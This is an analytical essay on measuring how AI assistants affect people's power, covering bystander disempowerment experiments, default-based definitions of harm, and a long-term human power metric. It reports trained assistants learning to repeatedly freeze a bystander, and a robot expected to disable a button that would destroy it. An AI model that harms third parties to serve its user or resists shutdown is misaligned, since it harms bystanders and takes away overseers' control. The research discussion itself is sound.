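An assistant can also reduce the power of someone who has never used it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for his colleagues to meet. They measure a bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much her choice of action affects where she ends up. If she has four moves and each leads to a different square, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block all four moves, she stays where she is whatever she chooses, and her empowerment is 0.

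They define the disempowerment of a bystander as

her empowerment with a reference assistant − her empowerment with the trained assistant,

with both figures added up over an episode. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the AI agent could still achieve, whereas this measures how much control a person has.

Yang and colleagues tested it in 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander walked to goal squares, which reappeared elsewhere once reached, while an assistant helped the user by moving boxes. In some runs, the assistant's reward was the user's empowerment. In others, the assistant inferred the user's goal and earned reward for helping the user reach it. The bystander never counted towards the reward. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted those in which the bystander lost empowerment.

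| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96 percent figure arose because assistants learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise to be removed. An assistant that increases the user's empowerment has less reason to do this, because it already calculates empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

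These percentages depend on what the reference assistant does. Yang and colleagues call the reference "no assistance", but in their experiments it was an assistant that chose its actions at random. They report no results for an assistant that stands still, though their cases suggest that using one would make a difference. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner at the start. The trained assistant leaves the box there because freeing the bystander never helps the user. A random assistant that can move any box is likely to move this one eventually. So the trained assistant disempowers the bystander compared with a random assistant, but not compared with an idle one, which would also leave the box in place.

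With freezing, the error can be in the opposite direction. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, and a bystander has 1.5 bits of empowerment on each step when free to move and none when trapped or frozen. In the corner, a random assistant moves the box after 10 steps. In an open room, a random assistant freezes the bystander for 20 steps in total, and the trained assistant freezes the bystander for 10.

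| | With a random assistant | With an idle assistant | With the trained assistant | Verdict against random | Verdict against idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 60 | 0 | 0 | Loses 60 | No change |
| Open room | 45 | 75 | 60 | Gains 15 | Loses 15 |

This makes it hard to compare the percentages above across rows. Yang and colleagues conclude that a more capable assistant doesn't always disempower bystanders more, because the rate falls from 56 to 27 percent in the column for user empowerment. But a random assistant that can freeze people probably does more damage than one that can only push boxes, so part of the fall may come from a lower reference. Comparing the two kinds of training is safer because both use the same layouts and the same reference, which cancels out when we subtract one assistant's figure from the other's in a given layout.

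The researchers also assume random movement when they estimate empowerment, meaning how much control the bystander has at a given moment. They simulate her first move and two more steps, with the assistant moving at random throughout. The estimate therefore reflects a box the assistant has already put in the doorway, but not the assistant's tendency to put one there whenever the bystander comes near.

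In a separate set of 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised that empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward, so designers who take this approach have to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

### A default action or a default level of welfare?

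Definitions of harm also need a default, though losing power isn't the same as suffering harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. They stress that the default needn't be doing nothing, and that ordinary statements about harm often assume a default without stating it. For instance, a doctor who asks whether a new treatment harmed a patient may be comparing it with the usual treatment. They leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question and give no general method for making it.

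*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022) instead uses a *default utility*, a level of welfare. Someone has been harmed only if she ends up below that level and a different action would have left her better off.

Suppose the bridge is closed one morning. Nadia's app sends her through the tunnel and she arrives 10 minutes late. If she had chosen her own route, she would have reached the closed bridge and arrived 30 minutes late. If the app had told her to take the train, she would have been on time.

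| Default | Did the app harm her? |
|---|---|
| Action: Nadia goes her own way | No, she arrives 20 minutes earlier |
| Action: the app recommends the train | Yes, she arrives 10 minutes later |
| Utility: arriving on time | Yes, because the train would have got her there on time |
| Utility: arriving no more than 15 minutes late | No |

If there were no train and no quicker road, the app would not have harmed her under the third default either. Her utility would still be below the default, but no other advice would have helped.

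Beckers and colleagues use the default utility to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. They discuss a case in which somebody could have made Robin better off but didn't. Robin has been harmed if the default is his welfare with the benefit, but not if it is his welfare without it. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for example in cases of euthanasia, and therefore about whether there was harm.

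A default utility can be easier to set than a default action, because a company could promise that its app will get people to work on time without predicting what they would do otherwise. But applying the definition still requires predicting whether some other action would have been better. The promise also resembles a moralized baseline, since it establishes what Nadia is entitled to.

### Measuring power without a default

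Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, seem to avoid choosing a default altogether. They measure a person's power by how many goals she could attain from the present state:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

V(g) is the probability that she attains goal g if she pursues it, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. Setting ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible results, each with a probability of one half if she chooses that toss, so she has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

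The robot's objective is to increase this power over the long term for everyone it affects. In a small gridworld with one person behind a locked door, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without ever knowing where the person wanted to go.

The formula does not include a scenario in which the robot is absent. To choose between two actions, the robot only has to compare how much power each leads to. But anyone who says that a robot has disempowered someone still has to specify a baseline.

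Each V(g) is also a counterfactual, because it depends on what would happen if the person pursued a goal she may not have. To calculate it, Heitzig and Potham have to specify the possible goals, a model of how people behave, and what the robot will do. The model of behaviour covers what people do out of habit (the default policy), how rational they are otherwise, and what they expect of one another.

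The result can depend on which goals are listed. Suppose Nadia can reliably drive to either of two towns. If the goals are the towns, she has 1 bit of power and loses all of it if either road closes. If the goals are eight streets in the first town and one in the second, she has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. She then loses all 3.17 bits if the road to the first town closes, but only 0.17 bits if the road to the second closes.

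The robot's own behaviour affects W, because W includes whatever the robot helps people to do. Suppose Nadia can reach 16 places with her app and only 2 without it. She has 4 bits of power with the app and 1 without it, but her W of 4 doesn't separate out the 3 bits that depend on the app. Destroying the app would reduce her W by those 3 bits. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it. If the baseline were what Nadia can do unaided, destroying the app would only return her to the baseline.

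To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start minimizing people's power. This brings back something close to Oberman's worst case. In a milder version, suppose the app has a 10 percent chance of no longer working. Nadia then has log₂ (2 + 14 × 0.9²) = 3.74 bits. If the app taught her to reach 8 places by herself, she would have log₂ (8 + 8 × 0.9²) = 3.86 bits. The app therefore gains 0.12 bits by teaching her, whereas it would gain nothing if it assumed it could never fail.

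A baseline also returns if the proposal treats people's power as a limit on what the robot may do instead of as its goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention that a robot could pursue some other aim as long as people's power never fell below its starting level, but they warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. For example, if a storm closed half the roads in Nadia's city, her power could fall below that level whatever the robot did.
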